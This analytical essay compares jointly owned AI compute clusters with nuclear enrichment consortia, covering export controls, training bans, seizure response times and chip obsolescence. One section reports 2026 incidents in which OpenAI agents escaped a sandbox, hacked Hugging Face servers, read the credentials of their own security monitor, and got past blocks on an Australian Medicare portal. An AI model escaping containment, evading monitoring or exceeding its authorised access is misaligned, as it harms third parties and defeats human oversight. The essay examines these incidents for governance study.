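Sastry, Heim and colleagues reach a more hopeful conclusion from much the same facts in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Data, algorithms and trained models are easy to share, but chips are physical objects, so a seller can refuse to supply them. Large clusters are hard to hide because they need thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. Regulators can also measure computing power.

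The critical parts also come from a handful of companies. Nvidia designs most of the chips, and a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures almost every leading one. TSMC depends on the Dutch company ASML for lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon.

The commentary's comparison with uranium also needs a correction, because natural uranium was never very scarce, as the Finnish power station's seven sources show. Enriched uranium was hard for a would-be weapon state to get because the few countries that could make centrifuges restricted their sale. AI chips are fairly similar, since sand is abundant but the lithography machines needed to make chips are scarce. The better question is whether the makers of chips and chip-making machines can keep their products from a determined country as well as the centrifuge makers did.

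### Smuggled chips, Chinese chips and changing rules

Smugglers have moved far more AI chips than Khan moved centrifuge parts. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the total through 2025 in two ways. The first counts the chips reported in indictments and news stories as having left legitimate channels, then adjusts for false reports and undetected cases, assuming investigators detect about a quarter of the trade. This gives about 530,000 H100-equivalents. The second estimates sales inside China from the number of dealers and the size of their orders, and gives about 700,000. The combined estimate is 660,000, with a 90 per cent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

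The largest case involves employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, whom prosecutors accuse of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers. Trade statistics also suggest diversion. Epoch AI reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

This supports the commentary's claim that the controls leak. The think tank CNAS judged in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) that smuggling was probably large enough to undermine the controls significantly. But even 660,000 chips are only about 3 per cent of the world's stock, and buyers in China often paid one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. The controls mainly made chips more expensive rather than unobtainable. Chinese companies can also generally rent chips legally in data centres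 abroad.

Chinese chips are a weaker substitute than the commentary predicted. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 against Nvidia's 5.9 million. Huawei's best chip has roughly half the computing performance of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Measured in H100-equivalents, Huawei's output would be 880,000 against Nvidia's 23 million, or less than 4 per cent.

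The shortage is mainly in high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. With only Chinese-made memory, Huawei's output could stay near 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's usable memory supply that year, its output would reach only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's. Epoch AI also expects controls on lithography machines to keep SMIC, the Chinese company that makes Huawei's chips, well behind TSMC until at least 2030.

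SemiAnalysis, a consultancy, is more optimistic about China. It thinks Chinese factories could make tens of millions of processor dies (the pieces of silicon that do the calculating) a year if they devoted all their advanced capacity to Huawei. The two forecasts don't really conflict, since a die without enough fast memory makes a poor AI chip. In 2025 Huawei's main AI chip still used processor dies from TSMC and memory from South Korean companies. The commentary may be right that the lead is temporary, but this evidence suggests it will last until about 2030.

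The country that controls the supply of chips must also be willing to restrict it. The United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. In April 2025 it added a licence requirement for the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules. It lifted that requirement in July. By 2026 Nvidia was preparing to sell China the more powerful H200. The Council on Foreign Relations estimated that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029.

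Few of those chips may reach China's data centres, because the two governments' rules conflict. Tom's Hardware, a technology news site, reported that American regulators require Chinese buyers to use the H200 only inside China, while Beijing has told its companies to keep Nvidia chips for their operations abroad. Nvidia says it is "effectively foreclosed" from the Chinese data-centre market. Still, the American position changed twice within about a year, as much for trade reasons as for safety. At Urenco, by contrast, any one of three governments could veto a transfer of centrifuge technology.

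A consortium could take over that role if it included the countries that control the supply chain. The founders in the Forethought plan include most of them. Together they could refuse to supply chips, memory and lithography machines to a country that broke the rules, including replacement chips for a cluster it had seized, though Taiwan would have to cooperate from outside. A European or Oxford-style consortium would have far less leverage. It would have the Dutch lithography machines if the Netherlands joined, but it would still have to buy its chips from Nvidia and TSMC like any other customer.

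### Banning frontier training elsewhere

The MAGIC and Forethought plans would ban large training runs outside the joint cluster, so the cluster wouldn't have to outcompete others. The limit would be 10²⁴ operations under MAGIC and 10²⁷ under the Forethought plan. The enrichment consortia never needed such a ban, because centrifuges were so hard to build that most countries couldn't compete, whether or not they had signed an agreement.

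The two limits would be very different to enforce. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so

chips needed = operations ÷ (10¹⁵ × seconds of training).

A training run of 10²⁷ operations over 100 days would need about 116,000 chips working at their rated speed. Real training runs well below that speed, so it would actually need more. The run would use at least 0.16 per cent of the world's annual AI computing capacity, about fifteen times the share of annual enrichment capacity that one bomb would have needed in 2004. This difference favours the consortium, because a cluster of that size is much harder to hide than a conference room full of centrifuges.

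MAGIC's limit is a thousand times lower, and 116 chips could reach it in 100 days. They would fill about fifteen eight-chip servers, which would cost around $3 million at the prices in Epoch AI's smuggling cases and would also fit in the conference room. Inspectors would have to look for such servers in universities, banks and ordinary companies. Sastry and colleagues advise regulators to leave small-scale computing alone, partly to protect privacy, and MAGIC's limit is hard to reconcile with that advice.

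A ban on the largest training runs might be easier to enforce within the United States than it sounds. The five companies that own 71 per cent of the world's AI compute are all American, and the government could regulate most of the relevant chips by dealing with those five and a few others. It would also have to monitor chips not currently used to train frontier models, because their owners could switch them to training.

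The limits would also become less effective over time. If better methods halved the computing needed for a given ability every year, a model that takes 10²⁷ operations today would take 1.25 × 10²⁶ in three years, an eighth of Forethought's limit. The members could lower the limit, but each reduction would bring in more companies and smaller clusters. The rate of halving is only an illustration, but computing needs are clearly falling. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, which has nearly 90 times fewer weights than xAI's Grok 4, did about as well on several tests after its developers selected its training data more carefully.

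Countries outside the agreement pose a more immediate problem. China, which would not be a founder of the Forethought project, had perhaps 1.9 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, including smuggled chips. A training run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need about 6 per cent of them for 100 days. Huawei's output for 2026 is much smaller than Nvidia's, but on paper it is more than seven times what the run needs. Export controls can keep China from matching total American computing power and may delay its largest models, but they can't keep it below a fixed limit that it could already exceed. In practice, exceeding the limit would be harder because Chinese chips are scattered. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's large data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has only 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

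MAGIC avoids this gap by asking every country to sign, but then the ban is only as strong as the weakest government's enforcement. A member could break it without inventing anything or building a secret factory, because its companies would already have the chips and be using them to run finished models. Its government could end the ban within its borders with a single order. The temptation would grow with the advantage the ban gave to whoever broke it.

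A working ban would also make the joint cluster more attractive to seize. If a government had seized a Urenco plant in 2004, the other owners could have bought enrichment elsewhere. Under MAGIC, a host that seized the cluster would gain the only up-to-date model and many of the people with recent experience of training one. Sastry and colleagues count this kind of concentration of power among the risks of controlling compute. The other governments could respond by lifting the ban and training on their own chips again, but they would start at least one full training run behind the host.

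## How fast a seized facility could be misused

When a host state seizes a jointly owned facility, the other owners can limit the damage only if they respond in time. They have to notice the seizure, agree on what to do and do it before the host gets what it wanted. As a condition, this is

time to detect + time to agree + time to act < time to harm.

Time to harm runs from the moment the host turns the facility to forbidden work until that work does serious damage. At an enrichment plant, it ends when the host has a bomb. Joint ownership mainly shortens the time to detect, because the partners have engineers and instruments on the site. Faster detection matters less in a breakout, which everyone knows about within a day or so. The partners must then agree on a response and carry it out before the host finishes its work.

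### The IAEA's deadlines

The IAEA plans its inspections around the time a country would need to turn diverted material into the metal parts of a bomb, which it calls the conversion time. The current (2022) edition of its Safeguards Glossary puts this at seven to ten days for highly enriched uranium that is already metal, and one to three weeks if it is in a compound such as an oxide. Plutonium or highly enriched uranium inside used reactor fuel would take one to three months. Natural or low-enriched uranium, which the country would first have to enrich, would take three to twelve months.

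These estimates assume a country that has already built the workshops, practised with dummy parts and finished every part of the bomb except the nuclear material. They leave out transport and final assembly.

The IAEA based its timeliness goals on the conversion times, so that inspectors would detect a diversion in roughly the time the country needs to use the material. The 2001 edition of the IAEA's glossary set the goals at one month for plutonium and highly enriched uranium, three months for the same materials in used fuel, and one year for natural and low-enriched uranium. The goals could be longer for countries where the IAEA had found no sign of hidden nuclear work. The 2022 edition no longer lists the three goals and describes a separate inspection plan for each country. But as of February 2026, IAEA guidelines still called for monthly checks of highly enriched uranium, according to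 the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026).

The IAEA's detection goals match the conversion times only loosely. A country that took highly enriched uranium oxide the day after an inspection could turn it into metal weapon parts within three weeks, before the next inspection. Inspectors might also miss the theft because they check only samples. The 2001 glossary gives two planned chances of detection for checks on the accounts, 90 per cent and 20 per cent. Few countries would have everything else ready, though, and the IAEA also relies on deterrence, since a government may hold back if it thinks inspectors could catch it early.

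### Half a day of enrichment

In a breakout at an enrichment plant, the host would control the whole plant, not just some diverted material. Arms-control analysts use the separative work formula to estimate how quickly the host could then enrich enough uranium for one bomb.

The IAEA's significant quantity of 25 kg of U-235 is contained in about 27.8 kg of uranium enriched to 90 per cent. Producing each kilogram of this from natural uranium, leaving 0.3 per cent U-235 in the waste, takes about 193 separative work units (SWU), so the total is about 5,400 SWU. A plant with a capacity of 5 million SWU a year does about 13,700 SWU a day, so it could do this work in about nine and a half hours.

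If the host started from a store of 3.5 per cent reactor fuel, it would need only about 2,000 SWU, which would take about three and a half hours. A small plant with a capacity of 5,000 SWU a year would need about thirteen months to do the same job from natural uranium.

For the large plant, half a day is a lower limit. The calculation assumes that every centrifuge is already making bomb material as efficiently as possible, but a commercial plant is set up to make reactor fuel. Most of the delay would therefore come from the host having to rearrange the plant before enrichment, then turn the gas into metal and build the rest of the weapon afterwards.

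A large plant could enrich enough uranium for a bomb before governments could arrange a meeting. The whole path to a bomb takes longer. It took Pakistan about ten years, although Pakistan had to build its plant first. The common contrast between slow nuclear technology and fast AI is therefore right about the whole path but wrong about enrichment alone.

Partners in a consortium share a plant partly to get a large one. A large plant is easier to inspect, but it would also let a host that seized it produce enough material for a bomb sooner. Nephew and Clawson, writing for the Washington Institute, recommend that planners assume a seizure when assessing both the centrifuges and any stock of nuclear material.

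### Running, fine-tuning and training

How quickly a host could misuse a seized AI cluster depends on whether it wants to run a model already on the site, fine-tune that model or train a new one.

If the host could get past any encryption on the weights, it could run a seized model within hours. It would only have to give the model new instructions, with no step comparable to converting uranium into metal. A model with a trillion weights needs about two eight-chip servers, so a cluster of 100,000 H100 chips could run about 6,250 copies at once, and each copy can work on many tasks.

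The owners might not be able to rely on the model to refuse harmful requests. Some of a model's caution comes from its training, but some comes from the software and standing instructions that the developer puts around it, and a host that controlled the machines could leave that software out. After an incident in July 2026, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran inside the ordinary ChatGPT software, according to CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site.

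If the model still refused, or lacked some speciality, the host could fine-tune it. A common rule of thumb is

operations = 6 × number of weights × tokens of training text.

Fine-tuning a model with a trillion weights on a billion tokens (about 750 million words) would take 6 × 10²¹ operations. A thousand H100s working at a third of their rated speed would need about five hours, and ten times as much text would take about two days. The host would need longer to collect good examples, but it could do that secretly on its own premises before the seizure.

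Training a new frontier model takes months. A run at the Forethought plan's limit would occupy 100,000 H100s for about four months at their rated speed, or nearly a year at a third of that speed. The host would also need researchers who could train such a model, and the cluster might deteriorate without outside parts and staff. The partners would have about as much time to respond as the IAEA estimates it takes to turn low-enriched uranium into bomb components.

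| What the host has on the day of the seizure | What it still has to do | Rough time |
|---|---|---|
| Highly enriched uranium metal | Make the metal parts of a bomb | 7 to 10 days |
| Highly enriched uranium in a compound | Convert it to metal and make the parts | 1 to 3 weeks |
| Low-enriched uranium | Enrich it, convert it and make the parts | 3 to 12 months |
| A trained model that already suits the purpose | Run it | Hours |
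| A trained model that doesn't | Fine-tune it | Hours to days |
| AI chips only | Train a model | Months to a year |

The nuclear times are the IAEA's conversion times, and the AI times are the estimates above. They are only partly comparable, because the nuclear times exclude final assembly and a running model may need days or weeks to do serious harm.

The host also chooses when to seize the cluster. If it wanted a new model, it could wait until the joint training run finished and seize the cluster the next morning, so the months of training would give the partners no protection. A civilian enrichment plant doesn't normally store highly enriched uranium, but a joint cluster that served its members would run its best model every day, so the host could seize a finished model at any time.

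### The Hugging Face attack

No government has seized an AI cluster, so the best evidence on how fast a seized one could be misused comes from 2026, when AI agents did things their developer had not authorised. An agent is a model that carries out a long task by itself, for example by writing and running programs.

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on hacking tasks in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. The agents got onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that stores and distributes AI models for other developers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to an unreleased research model running with reduced safeguards.

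The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face gained administrator control over several of its clusters in under 13 hours, according to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. Fortune (2026) dates the whole attack from 9 to 13 July and counts 17,600 actions, most of which failed, at a rate of one every 20 to 25 seconds. The research institute METR found that roughly 700 agents took part, as reported in the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

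Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which dates the break-in to 11 July. When Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, OpenAI got in touch to ask whether it had been affected. Three days later OpenAI was investigating a break-in on its own systems, but it did not realize the two incidents were the same until 20 July, when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen passwords and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. By then the FBI had known about the attack for some time, according to iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*.

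OpenAI owned the models and the machines they ran on, so it was roughly in the position of joint owners whose cluster someone was secretly misusing. It took about nine days after the break-in to realize that its own agents were responsible, although it had noticed warning signs weeks earlier, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The agents had read 956 stored secrets on OpenAI's systems, including login details for the sensors of its security monitoring tool. Owners who relied on sensors in a joint cluster would therefore want to keep them on a separate network from the models.

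### The Medicare breach

A smaller incident took much longer to detect. On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got past the blocks on a statistics website for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent reached aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that OpenAI found no evidence of access to patient records.

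The Australian government did not notice the breach, and the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, wants investigators to find out why, according to the Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The government later released emails and text messages that show the delays in detail, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out day by day:

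- OpenAI's security staff had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of past agent runs. That was up to 54 days after the breach.
- They emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September, 29 days later.
- The email went to an address for tips from the public, and nobody there saw it for almost 36 hours. Staff confirmed the flaw on 15 September.
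- The news reached the prime minister's office nine days after the email.

The head of government's office learned of the breach about three months after it happened. Fixing the flaw and investigating the incident would have taken days or weeks at most, so nearly all the delay came from people not looking, not telling others or not reading their email.

Joint owners could shorten several of these steps. Their engineers could alert several governments at once, and those governments could agree in advance who reads the alert. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI now aims to alert staff to a problem within 30 minutes and to pause the work automatically if nobody resolves it.

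### How much the incidents prove

These agents acted without permission inside a company that wanted to stop them, so the incidents are better evidence about secret misuse than about an open seizure. In a seizure, the partners would know at once who was responsible, so they would not need most of the nine days OpenAI took to trace the attack.

A host state could probably move faster than the agents did. They first had to escape a closed test environment, while a host could connect the cluster to the internet itself. It could also use many more than 700 agents. But Hugging Face didn't know an attack was coming. After a seizure, the partners' banks, hospitals and power companies would have some warning and could disconnect or repair their most exposed systems.

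The incidents also show how fast agents can gain access, but not how fast they can do harm. METR concluded that the agents were trying to get past a hacking test. They copied some code, and the Medicare agent read some statistics. An attacker who wanted to shut down a power grid would have to gain access to the right control systems and know what to do there, and neither case shows how long that would take.

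The detection times probably make monitoring look better than it is, because both come from incidents that someone eventually found. OpenAI found the Medicare breach only because the Hugging Face attack led it to search its old records. Slower and quieter misuse may never have been found.

### Agreeing and acting

The partners would also have to agree on a response, and governments can be slow. The IAEA's dealings with Iran are a recent example. Inspectors lost access to Iran's enrichment sites after Israel and the United States bombed them in June 2025. By then Iran had built up about 441 kg (972 pounds) of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which contains about 265 kg of U-235, or more than ten significant quantities.

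In February 2026 the IAEA still couldn't say how much highly enriched uranium Iran had or where it was. The IAEA's 35-country board reported Iran to the UN Security Council only on 9 September (Murphy, 2026, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*). That was nearly fifteen months after inspectors lost access, whereas the IAEA estimates that highly enriched uranium compounds can be converted into the metal parts of a bomb in one to three weeks.

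Reaching agreement took only part of that time. The United States and Iran were negotiating for some of it, and other governments had reason to wait. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, also stressed that the stockpile didn't mean Iran had a weapon. But the board had no automatic response. The only fast action came from two countries acting on their own, and the inspectors then lost their access.

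Nine owners of a joint cluster would probably agree faster than 35 countries, provided the host couldn't stop them. If the cluster copied Urenco's unanimity rule for responding to a seizure, the host could veto the response. Under the Forethought plan, the United States could use its majority to block any ordinary decision against itself. The treaty would have to take away the seizing country's vote, or set out the response in advance so that nobody had to vote. OpenAI's automatic pause works that way, but it depends on OpenAI controlling the machines. After a seizure, the partners would lose that control unless they could shut the machines down remotely.

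Other responses would take effect slowly. If the partners stopped selling chips to the host, the cluster would keep running on the chips it had, and trade sanctions could take months to hurt. A military strike on an ally's data centre is hard to imagine. A chip cutoff or sanctions might be quick enough to stop a host from training a new model, but not from using one it already had.

Partners who responded late to the seizure of an AI cluster could still prevent some of the harm, because the harm can build up over time. If a host used a seized enrichment plant to make a bomb, partners would have to act before it was finished. A host that used a seized model for cyber attacks might do some damage on the first day and much more over the following months. If the damage accumulated at a constant rate, stopping the attacks after one month instead of twelve would prevent eleven-twelfths of a year's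 damage.

How much warning the partners need therefore depends on which harm they fear most. The Forethought plan mainly addresses the risk of a government gaining lasting power over other countries. One day's use of a model would hardly achieve that, so the partners might have weeks or months to respond. A single devastating attack on their power grids or banks might take the host only a few days, and perhaps less if it had prepared the attack before the seizure.

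## How long a seized facility stays useful

A host that wanted lasting power over other countries would need to use a seized cluster for years, and it might go out of date in that time. If the chips lose their value quickly enough, the partners could wait the host out.

A machine's physical life ends when it breaks down beyond repair, and its economic life ends when it costs more to run than it earns. Its strategic life ends when rivals have machines so much better that it no longer gives its owner an advantage. For example, no air force would send a biplane into battle today, even one that can still fly.

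### Machines that last for decades

Centrifuges in European enrichment plants often spin for more than twenty years. They use little electricity, and stopping them can break them, so operators tend to keep them running even when demand is weak. Their economic life is therefore about as long as their physical life. Newer centrifuges each do more separative work, but this matters much less to a government that wants a bomb than to a company competing on price, because uranium enriched by an older machine is just as dangerous.

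Eurodif's Georges Besse plant became uneconomic while it still worked, because gaseous diffusion used so much electricity. In 2005 the IAEA group put the electricity for one separative work unit at close to $60, although its own assumptions (3,000 megawatts for 10 million units a year, at 3 cents per kilowatt-hour) come to about $79. The market price was $90 to $110, which left $11 to $50 for everything else. The plant was then producing about 8 million units a year, against a nominal capacity of 10.8 million. Until it closed in 2012, 33 years after it opened, France could in principle have used it to help make bomb material.

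CERN's Large Hadron Collider first circulated beams in 2008, and CERN plans to run an upgraded version until about 2041. The collider sells nothing, so its economic life lasts as long as the member states think the physics is worth the money. Its strategic life depends on how long it stays ahead of rival colliders. The Tevatron, near Chicago, was the world's most powerful collider until the Large Hadron Collider overtook it, and the US government closed it in 2011. Nobody is building a machine that would overtake the Large Hadron Collider, and the successor CERN has proposed would not start before the 2040s.

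### How long AI chips keep working

Estimates of the physical life of AI chips vary widely. BGR's *The Reason Why Data Center GPUs Have Such Short Lifespans* repeats a claim by an unnamed Google engineer that chips in constant heavy use last one to three years. It also quotes Google's chief technologist for AI infrastructure, who says the company's seven- and eight-year-old AI chips are still in full use.

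Measured failure rates support the longer estimate. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) reports that staff at Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois, replaced 0.36 per cent of its A100 chips per year and 0.82 per cent of its newer H100s. The H100 figure is based on only two replacements, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1 to 3 per cent. Even at 3 per cent, a seized cluster of 100,000 H100s with no spare chips would have about 86,000 working after five years.

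A much higher failure rate that is widely repeated, about 9 per cent a year, comes from Meta's account of training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, when faulty chips and memory interrupted the run 220 times in 54 days. Zeoli points out that Meta was counting interruptions, and that engineers can usually fix a memory error with a restart.

Those interruptions would still be a problem for a host. Meta's run stopped 419 times from all causes, or about once every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a run on 100,000 chips would stop about twice an hour. The host would need engineers and software that could restart the run each time, and it might have expelled the people who knew how to do this.

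### How long AI chips earn their keep

Companies spread the cost of a server over the years they expect to use it, which accountants call depreciation. The longer the expected life, the smaller the yearly cost and the higher the reported profit. The big technology companies have changed these estimates repeatedly:

- Alphabet, Google's parent company, went from four years to six in 2023, which cut that year's depreciation by $3.9 billion, according to *The Useful Life Question*.
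- Meta lengthened the life of most of its servers to 5.5 years in January 2025, cutting that year's depreciation by $2.92 billion, according to Hudson Labs' *Meta's Server Useful Life Went 4 to 5 to 5.5 Years*.
- Amazon shortened the life of some of its servers from six years to five on the same date. Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes* puts the added depreciation for 2025 at $1.4 billion.

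Amazon also retired some equipment early, at a cost of about $920 million in the last quarter of 2024. In a filing quoted by the investment newsletter Behind the Balance Sheet, it attributed this to the faster pace of technology, particularly in AI. Amazon and Meta changed their estimates of server life in opposite directions, but the new estimates are only six months apart.

According to the National Law Review, the investor Michael Burry thinks all these estimates are too long. He considers two to three years realistic and expects the largest companies to understate their depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Nvidia replied that its customers' experience supports four to six years. In October 2026 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, claimed eight years or more, partly because of software updates (*Nvidia*, 2026), though he has an interest in persuading buyers that the chips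 last.

Cooper's *Hyperscaler depreciation* (2026), written with less commercial interest in the question, is not persuaded that the companies' estimates are unreasonable. Rajgopal's *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (2026) is more useful for judging a seizure. It argues that evidence of a chip's physical life doesn't establish its economic life, because old chips that still work prove neither that the accounting is right nor that the investment pays.

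A rough calculation suggests that an owner would switch off an H100 in about seven years, when its rent no longer covered its electricity. Suppose the chip, with its share of the server and cooling, draws 1.4 kilowatts, and electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Running it then costs about 11 cents an hour. Suppose also that it rents for $2 an hour today, and that the rent falls by a third each year because newer chips do more for the same money. That yearly fall is based on Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, which puts the growth in AI chips' performance per dollar at 49 per cent a year since 2023.

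Cloud companies have retired chips at about that age. By Zeoli's count, Microsoft's Azure dropped the V100 after eight years, and Google dropped the P100 after nine.

Rents don't have to fall on this schedule. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said on a podcast in October 2026 that an H100 was worth more than it had been a year earlier because computing power was scarce. Feeley (2026), in *Millions Watched Zuckerberg Sip A Guinness. Nobody Heard What He Said Next*, contrasts this with investors' common assumption that chips lose most of their value within three or four years. Meta owns many H100s, so his remark is weaker evidence than rental prices over time would be.

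A host under a chip embargo would probably keep using its chips longer than any company would. Companies often replace working chips because newer ones do more with the same electricity and floor space. A host that couldn't buy newer chips would have no such reason to replace its old ones, and the embargo would make them more valuable to it.

### How fast a frozen cluster falls behind

The strategic life of AI chips is much shorter. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, found that the computing power of the leading clusters grew 2.5-fold a year between 2019 and 2025. If a host seized a cluster that matched the world's largest and never renewed it, then after t years

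share of the frontier = 1 / gᵗ,

where g is the yearly growth of the largest cluster. At 2.5-fold growth, the seized cluster would have 40 per cent of the frontier's computing power after one year, 16 per cent after two and 6 per cent after three.

Newer data suggest that a seized facility would lose its usefulness faster. Epoch AI found that the record for the largest single data centre has grown 3.3-fold a year since August 2024. That estimate is based on only ten record-holders, and simulating errors in the data gave rates from 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold a year.

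| Yearly growth of the largest site | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3-fold (Epoch AI, low end) | 43% | 19% | 8% |
| 2.5-fold (Pilz and colleagues, 2019–2025) | 40% | 16% | 6% |
| 3.3-fold (Epoch AI, since August 2024) | 30% | 9% | 3% |
| 5.1-fold (Epoch AI, high end) | 20% | 4% | 1% |

The actual decline would come in jumps, because companies open very large sites only occasionally. In November 2026 the largest known site was Colossus 2, with the equivalent of about 1.5 million H100s. Epoch AI expected no meaningfully larger site to open before the second half of 2027, so a host that seized a cluster of that size in late 2026 could stay level with the frontier for most of a year. By January 2028, when Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana to reach the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s, the host's cluster would have 41 per cent of Hyperion's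 capacity.

A cluster can also fall well behind the largest and still train a leading model. Pilz and colleagues found that the largest company-owned clusters consistently had about ten times the computing power that the largest training runs needed. A frozen cluster could therefore match the largest runs until the largest clusters were about ten times as powerful as it was. That would take about two years if their computing power grew 3.3-fold a year, and two and a half if it grew 2.5-fold. In practice the host would fall behind sooner, because the tenfold margin leaves out the experiments that developers run before the final training. Running a finished model is less demanding, and the host could keep doing that for as long as the chips worked.

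| | Physical life | Economic life | Strategic life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centrifuges | Often over 20 years | About the same | Decades for fuel; no clear end for bomb material |
| Georges Besse diffusion plant | At least 33 years | Ended when centrifuges became much cheaper to run | No clear end for bomb material |
| Large Hadron Collider | 2008 to about 2041, as planned | As long as members will pay | Until someone builds a more powerful collider |
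| AI chips | Probably 7 years or more | 5 to 6 years in company accounts; 2 to 3 according to Burry | About 2 years for training leading models; longer for running finished ones |

A seized cluster falls behind only if somebody else keeps building. Under MAGIC, which would ban frontier training everywhere else, there might be no rival cluster. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so a host that seized the only frontier cluster could stay ahead for roughly that long, unless other countries managed to pool the chips they already used for running models.

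### Whether obsolescence deters a seizure

A host that seized an enrichment plant could run its centrifuges for decades, so a refusal to supply new ones would hurt mainly if the host wanted to expand. Refusing to supply an AI cluster would hurt much sooner, because the host would fall further behind every month. The partners would only have to keep refusing to sell, without attacking anything or agreeing on a new measure.

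One estimate of the total gain from a seizure is the sum of the host's share of the frontier over all the following years. If the share declines as 1/gᵗ, where g is the frontier's yearly growth factor, the sum is 1 / ln(g), or about 0.84 years at 3.3-fold growth. A host that seized a frontier cluster and never renewed it would therefore get the equivalent of about ten months' use of a cluster that stayed at the frontier. By contrast, a newly built enrichment plant could give the host that seized it twenty or thirty years of nearly undiminished output.

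The supply of new chips matters most. Refusing the host spare chips would do little for several years, because chips rarely fail. Refusing software might do more, especially if Huang is right that updates lengthen a chip's life, but the host could keep using the versions it had. Nvidia supported the V100's generation in its programming software for eight years before dropping it.

By the same arithmetic, the host would have a reason to hurry, since about 45 per cent of its total gain would come in the first six months and 70 per cent in the first year. It would gain most by seizing the cluster just after a delivery of new chips. The partners could reduce this temptation by installing chips in many small deliveries, so that no day was particularly good for a seizure and the host always stood to lose the next batch.

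Obsolescence gives almost no protection against misuse that takes weeks. If the frontier's computing power grows 3.3-fold a year, a seized cluster would still have about 90 per cent as much after a month.

The penalty also works only on a host that has to buy its chips from the partners. If the cluster were in the United States, the government could probably buy new chips for it from American suppliers. The seized site would keep its value much longer, because the building and the electricity connection outlast several generations of chips. In October 2026 Microsoft extended the expected life of its data-centre buildings from 15 to 25 years, according to ServerNews' *Microsoft увеличила срок службы ЦОД до 25 лет*. A host with its own supply of chips would save about two years of construction by taking over a finished site.

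### Paying for the cluster again and again

Fast obsolescence is also a problem for a consortium whose facility nobody has tried to seize. Its members would have to find new money every few years, and each time they could reduce their share or leave.

Pilz and colleagues found that the hardware cost of the leading clusters grew by a factor of 1.9 each year. The largest in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, cost about $7 billion. If that trend continued, the largest in June 2030 would cost about $200 billion. A member that wanted to keep a tenth of a leading cluster would have paid about $0.7 billion in 2025 and would pay about $20 billion in 2030.

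Between 2019 and 2025, the computing power of the leading government and university clusters grew 1.9-fold a year, while that of the leading company clusters grew 2.7-fold. At those rates, a public cluster that matched the best company cluster at first would have about 35 per cent as much computing power three years later, despite continued expansion.

Europe's planned gigafactories would start further behind. Sieker (2025), in *Built for Purpose?*, gives their minimum size as 100,000 H100-equivalents, about 7 per cent of Colossus 2. A frontier cluster that stopped expanding would still have a larger share of the leading cluster's compute after two years of 3.3-fold annual growth. A host that seized a gigafactory would gain little lasting advantage over the leading companies, although it could still use the chips against weaker targets.

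Urenco's partners struggled to agree on money even though their machines last for decades. They planned to develop one centrifuge together, but each had already spent heavily on its own design and didn't want to write that off, so in 1974 they agreed to let each country continue with its own. They also disagreed about when to build new plants and how to sell the output, so they gave up equal stakes and let each host pay most of the cost of its own plant.

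Eurodif gradually moved in the same direction when Italy and Iran reduced their participation. In both consortia, the easiest way to settle a disagreement about money was to let the host pay more, which left the other members with less say.

The same thing could happen to a joint cluster much faster. Suppose the United States paid 52 per cent of a $7 billion cluster and its partners paid the rest. Three years later, a leading cluster would cost about $48 billion. If the partners could pay only twice as much as before, they would cover 14 per cent and the United States 86. If votes were proportional to contributions, the partners would have lost most of their influence without anyone breaking a rule.

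Members would also have to agree on how long the chips last, because the yearly cost depends on it. Feeley calculates that $15 billion of capacity costs about $2.7 billion a year if written off over 5.5 years and $3.75 billion a year if written off over four. Members could easily repeat the dispute between Burry and Nvidia over how long chips last, with poorer members arguing for the longer life.

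Partners can also disagree over a change of technology. Eurodif faced one such change in about thirty years, and the IAEA group thought some partners might find it unacceptable to rely on France's confidential assessment of the risks. The owners of an AI cluster would have to choose a new generation of chips every two years or so. But they would be better informed than Eurodif's shareholders, because chip companies sell the same products to many customers, who can test them and compare results.

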